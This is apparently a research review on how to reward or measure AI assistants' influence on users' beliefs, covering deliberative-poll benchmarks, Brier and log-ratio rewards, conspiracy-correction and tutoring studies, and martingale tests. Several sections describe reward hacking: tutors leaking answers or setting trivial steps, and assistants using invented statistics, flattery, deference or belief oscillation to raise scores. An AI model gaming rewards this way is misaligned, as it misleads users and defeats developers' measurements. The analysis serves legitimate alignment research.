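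| Gap between the parties | +0.03 (p = 0.71) | −0.31 (p = 0.02) |

The increase in spread was statistically significant, but it was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so some of it may have come from answering the survey twice. The experiment gives better evidence that the conversations failed to bring people's views closer together than that they drove them apart.

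Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the cause, because an assistant is more likely than a fellow citizen from the other party to tell users what they want to hear. They haven't tested this, though it would fit the experiments in which flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme. Another possible cause is that users never met anyone with a stake in the question, because a chatbot can only describe such people. According to Stanford News, attitudes at America in One Room shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others in the room.

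Even the average and the spread together miss some changes. If two people at 3 and 7 swap positions, neither figure changes, although both have reversed their views. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses deliberative polls with three measures that would help: whether people moved relative to one another, whether the group's views became more or less spread out, and whether those with extreme views moved towards the group's average. A benchmark that compared all three would be harder to satisfy by accident.

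### How far to trust the polls

DeliberationBench can be no better than the polls it relies on. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this with perfect neutrality. Specialists with opposing views checked the materials for the 2019 poll. This should catch slanted arguments, but it doesn't settle which proposals deserve discussion.

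The climate poll shows how hard it can be to judge a poll's neutrality from its results. Participants who began with the most conservative views on climate policy showed the biggest increase in agreement with factual statements about climate change. Readers will see this as learning or as steering by the organisers, depending on whether they trust the briefing. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) says that the process neither biases nor polarises opinions, but Fishkin invented the method and holds its trademark, so independent evidence would carry more weight.

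A more specific concern is that Meta ran the chatbot forum with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, and also made one of the models that Hewitt and colleagues tested, Llama 4 Scout. An independent committee vetted the briefing materials, and there is no evidence that Meta influenced the results. But some proposals concerned issues that affect Meta's business, such as whether chatbots may use people's past conversations without telling them. If DeliberationBench became an official test, companies would have an incentive to sponsor the polls that set the standard for their own products.

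The samples are also less random than the description of a deliberative poll suggests. For the American part of the forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 people from a panel that anyone can join. Of these, 1,357 were interested in taking part, 968 received an invitation and 393 completed the process. YouGov weighted the results to match the population's age, education and other characteristics, but weighting can't fully correct for the participants' willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. Kroner Dale and colleagues say they have to assume that people in another sample wouldn't have changed their minds in a dramatically different way.

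Deliberative polling also comes from a Western liberal tradition, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that other traditions may have different ideas of good influence. All their data are American, and they suggest repeating the work elsewhere. Some of the polling on chatbots already exists, because the forum also took place in Brazil, Germany and Spain. Participants' agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by over 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States but by only 2.9 points in Brazil, so an assistant that matched the American shift might move Brazilian users too far.

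Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll on it, and they expect to need new polls on many of the topics they kept. Chatbots are an obvious topic for a new poll, because by October 2024, when Meta held its next forum, the discussion had turned to AI agents that act on a user's behalf (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). Kroner Dale and colleagues think a steady supply of polls is feasible if the organisations that run them get enough funding.

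The opinions that polls produce may not last either. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) includes a discussion question about why participants in America in One Room eventually went back to their old views. The climate poll seems to have had a more lasting influence. A year later, participants who considered climate change important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, and the control group showed no such link. DeliberationBench compares only immediate changes, so an assistant could match a poll at first and have quite different effects later.

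The hardest case for the benchmark is an assistant that informs people better than the poll did. When discussing a tax, for example, it might explain evidence that the experts in 2019 didn't have, and opinion might then move in the opposite direction from the poll. Hewitt and colleagues agree that it would be wrong to penalise this. They propose investigating large differences one at a time, with particular suspicion of those that benefit the company that made the model. This is sensible, but it requires investigators to judge whether the poll or the assistant gave people better reasons, which the benchmark was meant to make unnecessary.

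### Why not to train on it

Hewitt and colleagues say that developers should not optimise for DeliberationBench. Kroner Dale and colleagues add that a perfect correlation with the polls isn't the most desirable result, but they consider a zero correlation concerning and a negative one especially so.

Noise gives one reason not to aim for a perfect correlation. Chance affects the average shifts in both the polls and the conversations, so even an assistant with exactly the same true effects as deliberation would show a weaker correlation:

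observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the shares of real variation between proposals in each set of data. If 70 per cent of the variation is real in the polls and 50 per cent in the conversations, a perfect match would appear as √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.59. Larger experiments would reduce the noise in the conversations but not in the old polls. An assistant trained to match the polls' results ever more closely would eventually learn to reproduce their random errors.

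Training on the benchmark would also require a score for each conversation. The simplest would be the directed reward for belief change, with the poll's average shift determining which side the assistant takes. This score would create the same incentives as the reward model that selected persuasive replies, including an incentive to give only facts that support the assistant's case. Kroner Dale and colleagues warn that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments.

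Suppose a deliberative poll on the bypass had lowered average support. The assistant would earn reward whenever a user became less supportive of it, even if she had a good answer to the objection about new drivers. In a real poll, some participants move against the average, often for good reasons, but under this reward they would all count as failures.

A developer could instead score groups of users and reward the assistant when their average shift matched the poll's, which would allow individuals to differ. But if the poll had raised support by one point, the assistant could match it by moving every user one point, or by moving the most suggestible fifth five points and leaving the rest alone. This metric would also reward more forceful persuasion, because the assistant would have to produce in a ten-minute chat a shift that took the poll's participants a weekend.

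Because the results of these polls are public, an assistant could raise the score even more quickly by telling users that citizens who spent a weekend discussing a proposal ended up supporting it. That may be true, and it is some evidence for the proposal. But users who changed their ratings because of it would be deferring to other people's deliberation without doing any of their own.

Kroner Dale and colleagues would rather use the benchmark to check new models before release, alongside tests of whether a model leads people to true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly. Since nobody can run a large human experiment for every new model, they plan to use simulated users and to run a study with real people only if the simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to validate the simulation against human data first, which will be essential because language models' stated beliefs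 can drift without good reason. A false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary experiment, but if a model wrongly passed the simulation, no study with people would follow to catch the mistake.

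## Rewarding movement towards a right answer

A deliberative poll provides a standard for questions that have no agreed answer. When the answer is known, a developer can instead reward the assistant only for moving the user's credence towards it. The assistant would then lose reward whenever it persuaded a user of a falsehood. The main weakness of this score is that it doesn't measure how the assistant changed the user's mind.

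### Two ways to score the change

The simplest version uses the Brier score:

reward = Brier score before − Brier score after

Suppose a user's credence in a true claim rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The squared gap between her credence and the truth falls from 0.8² = 0.64 to 0.5² = 0.25, so the assistant earns 0.39. If the claim is false, the assistant loses 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 for the same change. Losses are subtracted from gains, so moving the user back and forth earns nothing.

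The other common version takes the logarithm of a ratio:

reward = log(credence in the right answer after / credence in it before)

This gives equal reward for every doubling, whether from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8. The two formulas agree on which changes are good but value them very differently:

| Change in credence in a true claim | Brier reward | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.17 | 2.30 |
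| 0.20 → 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 → 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 → 0.50 | −0.21 | −0.47 |

The log ratio gives the most credit for getting someone to consider a truth she had almost ruled out. That is attractive in principle, but people can't report such small credences reliably. Someone who puts a slider at 2 instead of 1 out of 100, perhaps by accident, doubles her reported credence and would earn three-quarters as much credit as for a move from 20 to 50. If she starts at 0, the ratio is undefined. The Brier version is therefore better suited to people, and the log ratio to language models, whose probabilities a developer can read to many decimal places.

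Like other scores for movement, both formulas give no reward when a user rightly keeps her view. This matters less if training compares several conversations that start from the same credence. The starting score is then the same for all, so a conversation that leaves her credence in a true claim at 0.9 still ranks above one that lowers it to 0.6.

### When the belief is the model's own

The best-known use of the log ratio doesn't involve users' beliefs at all. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, describe ΔBelief-RL, a method for training language models to ask informative questions. They used the game of 20 Questions, in which the model has to identify a secret word by putting yes-or-no questions to another model. After each answer, the researchers measured the probability that the questioner itself gave to the secret word.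 The reward for each turn was

result of the game + λ × max(log ratio, 0) + penalties

where λ sets how much the change in belief counts, and the penalties discourage repeated questions and long games.

A model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained with the belief reward won 33.7 per cent of games on words it hadn't trained on, compared with 24.4 per cent for the same model trained without it. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than a hundred times larger, won 14.4 per cent. But the reward measures what the assistant learns from the person or model answering it. In a conversation about the bypass, it would reward the assistant for finding things out from the user, even if the user learned nothing.

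Because of the "max", the formula does not penalize a fall in belief, which would also cause trouble if a developer applied it to users. In 20 Questions this is fairly safe, since the answers come from another model and extra turns carry a penalty. But an assistant rewarded for a user's beliefs could repeatedly lower her belief in a true claim from 0.5 to 0.2, correct itself, and earn 0.92 for the recovery.

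*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu et al., 2025) also rewards the assistant for improving its own beliefs, in this case about what kind of user it is talking to. In the paper's example, a teaching assistant first thinks a student is equally likely to prefer stories or hands-on activities. It asks, the student says stories, and the assistant's credence in the right answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With simulated users, assistants trained this way learned more about users and adapted to them better than assistants trained without the extra reward.

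Wan and colleagues rely on a theorem that such rewards can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best overall. This holds if each turn's extra reward is the change in some function of the assistant's belief, with a suitable discount for later turns. Falls must count as well as rises, so the theorem wouldn't cover the clipped reward in ΔBelief-RL. It is also little help with a growth score, where changing the belief is the goal rather than just an aid to learning.

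One of their variants rewards the assistant for becoming more certain, even if it is wrong. The assistant would earn the same reward for being 90 per cent sure that the student prefers hands-on activities whether or not the student does. A growth score based on users' confidence would have the same fault, so the Brier and log-ratio versions both need an answer key.

### Correcting false beliefs

Rewarding users' movement towards the truth makes sense only if conversations can produce that movement. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to an AI substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,193 Americans, designed to explain why.

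Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model summarized this in one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The study included only people whose rating was at least 50. The AI then argued against the theory, and the participant rated the same statement again.

In the first experiment, an ordinary conversation lowered average confidence from 80.5 to 69.6. If all the theories were false, the average Brier score fell from about 0.67 to 0.54, so the assistant would have earned 0.13 per conversation. (Squaring the two averages would give a drop of 0.16, but people's ratings also became more spread out, and squaring gives extra weight to those who remained confident.) Of the people who started above 50, 16.5 per cent ended below it.

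The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Version | Average fall in belief (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Ordinary conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
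| *Second experiment* | |
| Ordinary conversation | 14.6 |
| One message tailored to the participant | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

The effect clearly weakened only when the researchers removed the evidence and reasoning. The AI then turned to stories, metaphors and appeals to the harm that conspiracy beliefs cause, and these worked much less well. This is encouraging, because it suggests that an assistant rewarded for correcting false beliefs would do best by supplying good evidence.

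They still worked a little. The fall of 3.8 points is about a third of the ordinary effect, although some of that fall may have come from people answering the same question twice, as in the unrelated conversations. The experiment had too few people in each group to detect differences smaller than about 6 points, so some of the other features may matter more than the table suggests.

Conversation seems to add fairly little. A single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the effect of a conversation (plausible range 58 to 101 per cent). A truth-based reward could therefore favour an assistant that lectures, provided the lecture addresses the user's own reasons.

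Some of the movement may also come from deference to the AI. Costello and colleagues pooled the second experiment with the two from 2024 and found that the effect was 2.1 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Even people with low trust moved by nearly 11 points relative to the control group, so deference can't explain most of the movement. But an assistant could raise its reward by encouraging users to trust it, and users who trust it more may check its claims less.

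The conversations may also work better on people who are willing to reconsider. In the first experiment from 2024, the effect was 3.7 points larger among people who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. They filled it in about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds may have led some of them to describe themselves as more open-minded.

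Costello and colleagues point out that some conspiracies are real. Participants in their experiments had to believe a conspiracy theory to be eligible, so a developer using this design as a reward would have to check separately whether each theory was true. Otherwise the assistant would also earn reward for talking people out of true beliefs.

*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment on false or unsupported beliefs common among Democrats or Republicans. Participants talked to GPT-4o for five rounds or five minutes, and 29 per cent switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one. For example, someone who had first chosen the statement that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election later chose the statement that there was not. Everyone talked to GPT-4o, so we don't know how many would have switched if the researchers had only asked again.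 The number would probably be small, since only 1.5 per cent of Costello's control group crossed the midpoint, but the comparison is inexact because Costello's participants rated a statement instead of choosing between statements.

Participants who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs more. Telling participants truthfully that it was ChatGPT had no such effect. The conversations did not reduce confidence in two of the Republican-aligned beliefs, on the causes of climate change and the safety of Covid vaccines. A reward for correcting errors would give an assistant little reason to raise such subjects if easier ones were available.

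### True claims, false claims and internet search

If a score is based only on belief in true claims, an assistant that makes users more inclined to agree with everything would appear to have taught them a lot. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, avoided this problem by measuring belief in both true and false statements.

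In the main experiment, 1,147 people in the UK rated statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or an internet search engine, and rated all the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

Under the Brier reward, an assistant that raises a user's credence from 0.5 to 0.7 on every statement gains 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 for each true statement and loses 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 for each false one. If the statements include equal numbers of both, making the user more credulous lowers the total reward.

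People who used a chatbot came to believe true statements more and false ones less, and people who used a search engine did so by almost the same amount. In a statistical model, doing research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that figure by 0.02 (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.13). The chatbots' main advantage was speed, as people took about 18 minutes with them and 20 with a search engine.

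This complicates calculating a reward, because the chatbot's users improved but would have improved just as much without it. To measure what an assistant adds, a developer may need to compare what the user learned with what they would have learned elsewhere in the same time. Other experiments have made similar comparisons. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that ChatGPT users learned more about crime rates and vaccine safety than people with no help, but about as much as people using Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters in November 2024 either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or an ordinary digital version of the guide. The chatbot's users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. A Brier reward would reward both improvements, because it penalises overconfidence as well as wrong answers.

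Luettgau and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic in an experiment with 1,711 people. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. This is surprising because flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme in other experiments, but those concerned opinions rather than statements with a right answer. People who set out to research a factual question may also be harder to mislead.

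Looking up information with either a chatbot or a search engine did, however, lead people to agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, even though the researchers had tried to balance the material politically. A developer who rewards accuracy may therefore also shift users' politics, and would have to check whether the choice of factual questions caused the shift.

### Tutors that give away the answer

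Researchers have already trained models on learning outcomes in mathematics, where there is always an answer key. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor a simulated student, played by Llama 3.1 8B. The student found the problems hard, with a success rate between 1 and 60 per cent before any help. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student attempted the same problem several times with the conversation still in view. The tutor's reward was

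share of correct answers − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

The judges, which were copies of a larger model, checked that the tutor had been helpful and had not given away the answer. The penalty for failing either check was set by λ.

The penalty is necessary because the easiest way to get a student to produce the right answer is to tell her what it is. Without the penalty, the tutor learned to do this in nine conversations out of ten:

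| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Rewarded only for the judges' approval | 7.6 | 3.4% |

With λ at 0.75, the trained tutor gave away the solution about a third as often as the untrained one, and the student's success rate rose more than twice as much. A tutor trained only to satisfy the judges (bottom row) rarely gave anything away, but it helped the student less than the untrained model did.

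Suppose that giving away the answer leads to a 90 per cent success rate and a good hint leads to 50 per cent. If λ is 0.75 and the judges always notice when the answer is given away, giving it away earns 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, less than the 0.50 for the hint. But if the judges notice only 40 per cent of the time, the average penalty falls to 0.30 and giving away the answer earns 0.60, more than the hint. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to make up for the leaks that the judges miss.

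Tutors trained with small penalties often got around the rule, for example by asking the student to complete "2+3=?" when 5 was the solution or part of it. *PEARL* (2026), which describes another tutoring system, therefore defines leakage more broadly. Its judge also checks whether the tutor supplies the key calculation or does the student's main reasoning before she has had a chance to try. General strategies, open questions and summaries after she has finished are allowed. Students can also cause leaks. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) reports that tutors trained to teach well still often give away the answer to students who set out to extract it.

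Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored single messages instead of whole conversations. For each point in a conversation, they collected several possible tutor messages and gave each one the score

λ × (predicted chance that the student's next reply is correct) + (1 − λ) × (quality of the teaching)

with λ set to 0.5. One model predicted the student's reply from what she had said so far, and GPT-4o rated the teaching against a list of principles, including not giving away the answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the messages with higher scores. Its predicted chance of getting a correct reply rose to 65 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 45 per cent for human tutors. GPT-4o rated its teaching about as highly as its own.

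The trained tutor did this mostly by setting easier tasks. In one conversation, a student was working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sold for $30 a half-dozen. GPT-4o told her the profit on each half-dozen and asked for the total. The trained tutor asked, "If \$50 is for 12, how much is \$50 divided by 2?" The predicted chance of a correct reply was 59 per cent after GPT-4o's message and 84 per cent after the trained tutor's.

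Breaking a problem into small steps is often good teaching, and Scarlatos and colleagues note that most of the tutor's questions involved more than simple arithmetic. But the score doesn't distinguish useful steps from trivial ones, since both lead to correct replies. An assistant discussing the bypass could raise its score by asking only questions that the user is bound to get right.

It is also unclear how well people can predict which messages will help. Two university students ranked messages from the trained tutor, GPT-4o and human tutors by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply. On average they preferred the trained tutor's messages, but the correlation between their rankings was 0.06, barely above chance.

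Neither team tested its tutor on real students, and both say someone should. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues add that a better reward would come from a later test on related problems. Such a test would also be harder to game, because a student who has merely copied an answer can't use it on a different problem. The equivalent for beliefs would be to ask the supporter of the bypass about another road. Having been told the right answer about the bypass wouldn't help her with that question, but understanding why new roads attract new drivers would.

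### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If a tutor gives away an answer, the answer is at least correct. In an argument about facts, an assistant may use an invented statistic to lead someone to a true belief. Rewarding movement towards the right answer would give the assistant as much credit for this as for a sound argument, as would a score for measured change.

The score can also penalize good thinking. Suppose a user has 0.9 credence in a true claim because she read it in a newsletter. The assistant shows her that only 60 per cent of the newsletter's claims are true, and she sensibly lowers her credence to 0.6. Because this claim is true, the assistant loses 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15.

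This second fault can disappear over many conversations. When the newsletter is right, which happens 60 per cent of the time, the assistant loses 0.15. When it is wrong, the assistant gains 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45. The average is a gain of 0.09. In general, if a proportion p of such claims are true, moving a user from a to b earns on average

(a − p)² − (b − p)²

which is largest when b equals p. The assistant does best by leaving users with the credence that the evidence supports.

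However, this holds only if the training questions include true and false claims in realistic proportions. An assistant trained only on debunked theories would learn that arguing against a conspiracy theory is always rewarded.

It also assumes that the assistant knows no more about the answer than the evidence it can show the user. If the assistant knows that the newsletter's claim is true, it gets the highest reward by pushing her confidence all the way to 1, even without a good argument. This would happen often, because a capable assistant will already know most settled answers. Training on forecasts of future events would help, because the assistant couldn't know the outcomes, but the developer would have to wait for them.

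Averaging doesn't help with the invented statistic, because the assistant earns the same reward each time it uses one to get the user to the right answer. The developer would need a separate penalty for false statements, like the one for an assistant rewarded for persuasion. This reward also can't be used for questions that have no right answer, such as many of those in deliberative polls. An assistant trained on both kinds of question might learn to turn discussions of values into discussions of checkable facts, since only the facts would be rewarded.

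### A test that needs no answer key

You can check some aspects of people's reasoning without knowing the right answer. If you expect an article you are about to read to lower your credence in a claim, you already have a reason to lower it. A rational person's expected future credence should therefore equal their current credence. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

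A rise and a fall need not be equally likely. Suppose the supporter of the bypass, at 0.8, is waiting for a traffic study that will move her to either 0.9 or 0.5. If she is rational, she should expect to move to 0.9 with a probability of 75 per cent, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. The small rise is more likely than the large fall, but the average change is zero.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They take many questions, record a credence before and after some reasoning on each, and fit a straight line:

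change in credence = M × credence before + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, high credences tend to rise more than low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If it is negative, credences tend to move back from the extremes.

They applied the score to six language models as the models reasoned in writing about forecasting questions, ChangeMyView posts and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed at each step. When the models reasoned alone, rather than in debates with copies of themselves, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.10 on ChangeMyView posts, 0.09 on papers and 0.04 on forecasts. Instructing the models to think critically made little difference overall.

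On forecasting questions, where the answers eventually became known, models with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. He and colleagues didn't find this pattern for the scientific papers, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to treat as correct answers. The evidence that the score tracks accuracy therefore comes from forecasting, although the score would be most useful on questions whose answers can't be checked.

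He et al. tested only models and left systems involving both people and AI to future work. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also apply the martingale property to models. But the score could also reveal an assistant's effect on its users. If a flattering assistant moves users from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.2 to 0.1, the slope is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, so the test would detect the flattery without anyone knowing who was right. An assistant that argues against whatever each user thinks might move both groups to 0.5, which would give a slope of −1.

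People's ratings would need careful handling, because mean reversion, as in the climate poll, makes the slope look more negative. *LLM sequential decision making* describes the cause, which is that the random error in one measurement enters two consecutive changes with opposite signs. Suppose people's real credences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the error in each rating has one of 10 points, and the true slope is 0.10. The measured slope would be

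(0.10 × 400 − 100) / (400 + 100) = −0.12

so users who were becoming entrenched would seem to be moving towards the middle. A developer could avoid this by asking two similar questions at the start, using one to predict the change and the other to measure it.

A slope of zero can also be misleading. If an assistant raises everyone's credence by 0.1 in a claim that suits its developer, M is still zero, because the rise doesn't depend on where people started. The developer would also have to check the average change. But a change that looks predictable isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. Costello's participants had chosen theories that were mostly false, so good evidence should have lowered their confidence on average. The test works only if people's starting credences are about right overall.

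*LLM sequential decision making* also uses a test, named after Augenblick and Rabin, that compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a single claim, movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence. Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the credence, so it is highest at 0.5. Averaged over many claims, a rational person's movement should equal the fall in her uncertainty. A user who goes from 0.8 to 0.5, back to 0.8 and to 0.5 again has a movement of 3 × 0.3² = 0.27, while her uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.25. One such case doesn't prove that she is overreacting, but if an assistant's users regularly moved this much without becoming surer, they would be overreacting to what it told them.

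He and colleagues suggest that a developer could train on the Martingale Score. This would be risky if the score measured an assistant's effect on users. The score describes a group of conversations, so a developer couldn't use it to tell which of them deserved a reward. An assistant could also get a perfect score by never changing anyone's mind, or by flattering some users and contradicting others until the two effects cancelled out. It would be safer to train the assistant on something else and use the score to check the result.

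## Measuring intellectual humility after a guided dialogue

A user may learn why new roads attract new drivers without becoming more willing to reconsider their other beliefs. To reward an assistant for increasing that willingness, a developer would have to score a lasting disposition rather than a particular belief. Intellectual humility is the obvious candidate, because psychologists already have questionnaires for it and a 2026 trial reports that twelve minutes with a chatbot can raise it.

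### A twelve-minute lesson

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, recruited 400 American adults online and randomly assigned half of them to a structured conversation with GPT-4.1. They told the model to teach three parts of humility: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views, and being willing to revise beliefs on strong evidence. In each reply, the model had to use 20 to 40 words and ask one open question that built on what the participant had just written. This method is a form of Socratic questioning, which gets people to examine their own assumptions.

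The conversation had three stages of about four minutes each. They followed Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning tasks from remembering an idea up to creating something with it. Participants first recalled the three parts and explained humility in their own words. They then applied it to given scenarios and analysed their own responses. In the last stage, they came up with situations where humility would help or its absence would cause trouble, and justified their choices.

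The other 200 people talked to the same model for a similar time about firefighters, their experience of American healthcare, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) before the conversation, immediately after it, and two weeks later. One statement was "I question my own opinions, positions, and viewpoints because they could be wrong." The humility score is the average of the six ratings.

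Earlier attempts to raise general humility had mostly failed. Mahjabin and Baten mention a five-week philosophy course and a week-long philosophy camp that did not reliably raise it. Guided conversations between people have had more success. Thorson and colleagues (2025), cited by Mahjabin and Baten, found that such conversations raised humility more when people felt affiliated with their partner.

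Mahjabin and Baten argue that their chatbot works without this bond, partly because people are less afraid of embarrassment with an AI. But they also told GPT-4.1 to be friendly, accepting and trustworthy, reasoning that people are humbler when they feel understood. Their surveys didn't ask how participants felt about the chatbot, so its warmth may have contributed to its effect.

### What tripled

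The dialogue group's average score rose by about 0.19 points more than the control group's, and the gap was the same two weeks later:

| Change since the start | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue about humility | +0.26 | +0.14 |
| Unrelated conversation | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Gap | 0.19 | 0.19 |

A gap of 0.19 points is roughly one extra step on one of the six statements. Mahjabin and Baten call the effect moderate, at 0.46 standard deviations, but they appear to use the standard deviation of people's changes in score. Measured against the standard deviation of humility scores at the start (0.76 points), the gap is about 0.25 standard deviations, which usually counts as small.

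The paper also says that the dialogue tripled the rate of "reliable individual improvement". To count, a person's score had to rise by more than measurement error would normally explain:

1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − α) = 1.96 × √2 × 0.763 × √(1 − 0.864) ≈ 0.78 points

where SD is the spread of scores at the start and α measures how consistently the six statements hang together. In practice a person had to raise her ratings by at least five steps in total. Straight after the conversation, 14.5 per cent of the dialogue group had done so, against 4.5 per cent of the control group, or 29 people against 9. So the dialogue made a large improvement three times as likely, but it didn't make anyone three times as humble, and most people's scores changed too little to count. Some had no room to improve. The average was already 5.9 out of 7 at the start, and anyone who began above 6.17 couldn't have gained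 five steps.

Mahjabin and Baten found no detectable decay in the gap between the dialogue and control groups over the two weeks. The dialogue group lost nearly half of its own gain, but the control group's score fell by about as much. The estimate is imprecise, so up to half of the effect may have faded.

They acknowledge that they don't know what happens after 14 days. Two weeks is a short time to test for a change in a trait, since even a change in a single opinion can last longer. In the persuasion study, over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. So we can't tell from the follow-up whether participants acquired a new disposition or just a new opinion of themselves.

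### Knowing which answers look humble

The chatbot taught participants almost exactly what the questionnaire then asked about:

| Part of humility in the lesson | Statement in the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Knowing the limits of one's knowledge | "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." |
| Openness to opposing views | "I recognize the value in opinions that are different from my own." |
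| Willingness to revise beliefs | "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence." |

A demand effect occurs when participants work out what a study is meant to find and answer accordingly. Someone who has just spent twelve minutes explaining the benefits of humility knows which answers look humble. She may give those answers sincerely, because describing open-mindedness so well may have convinced her that she has more of it. The control group didn't explain the benefits of humility, so the comparison can't separate people who became humbler from people who learned to describe themselves that way.

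Mahjabin and Baten defend the questionnaire by arguing that it asks about people's habits, not directly about how humble they are. They cite evidence that the wish to look good doesn't unduly affect such scales. But that evidence concerns the scales in general and may not hold straight after a lesson on the subject. They also point out that some people changed a lot and others hardly at all, which they take as a sign of real changes in thinking. People would also differ, though, in how readily they picked up on which answers were expected.

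Rating one's own humility is paradoxical even without a lesson, because it takes some humility to notice that one lacks it. In *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale*, a doctoral dissertation on the scale used in the trial, Westbrook (2022) imagines someone who dismisses any evidence against his important beliefs as false. If you ask him how he responds to contrary evidence, he won't think of those occasions, because he remembers them as times he rejected falsehoods. A humbler person remembers her lapses and gives herself a lower score. A dialogue that taught people to see their limits might therefore lower some of their scores.

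Westbrook suspects that the scale mainly measures how much people value humility. He tested it on 481 Americans and found that scores had little or no connection with holding unwarranted beliefs, such as that childhood vaccines cause autism. Scores also had no connection with being certain of such beliefs, or with holding them after claiming to have researched the matter carefully. High scorers had a larger bias blind spot, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect of humble people. They were more likely to think that biases that affect everybody affect other people more than themselves.

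### How well the measures agree

Researchers don't fully agree on how to define intellectual humility, so some mismatch between measures is to be expected. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intellectual Humility*, nearly all definitions include awareness that one may be wrong, but researchers disagree about whether to add features such as open-mindedness or a love of learning.

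One alternative to self-ratings is to ask people who know the person well. In *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, participants rated themselves, and so did friends, relatives and others who had known them for 14 years on average. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.47 for modesty and 0.34 for open-mindedness, and slightly less for the other two parts of the scale. Acquaintances aren't necessarily better judges because, as Cardiff University's *Am I Humble?* points out, they can't see a person's inner doubts.

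Behaviour in an argument agrees with self-ratings even less. Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, recorded 303 people discussing university tuition fees in small groups. Linguists coded what each person said, and the researchers calculated

humility = qualified engagement − boosted conviction − servility

Qualified engagement covers replies such as "okay but", and boosted conviction covers words such as "obviously". Servility is higher when more of a person's contributions are just "yeah". The resulting measure was essentially uncorrelated with all four parts of a self-report questionnaire (−0.07 to 0.05).

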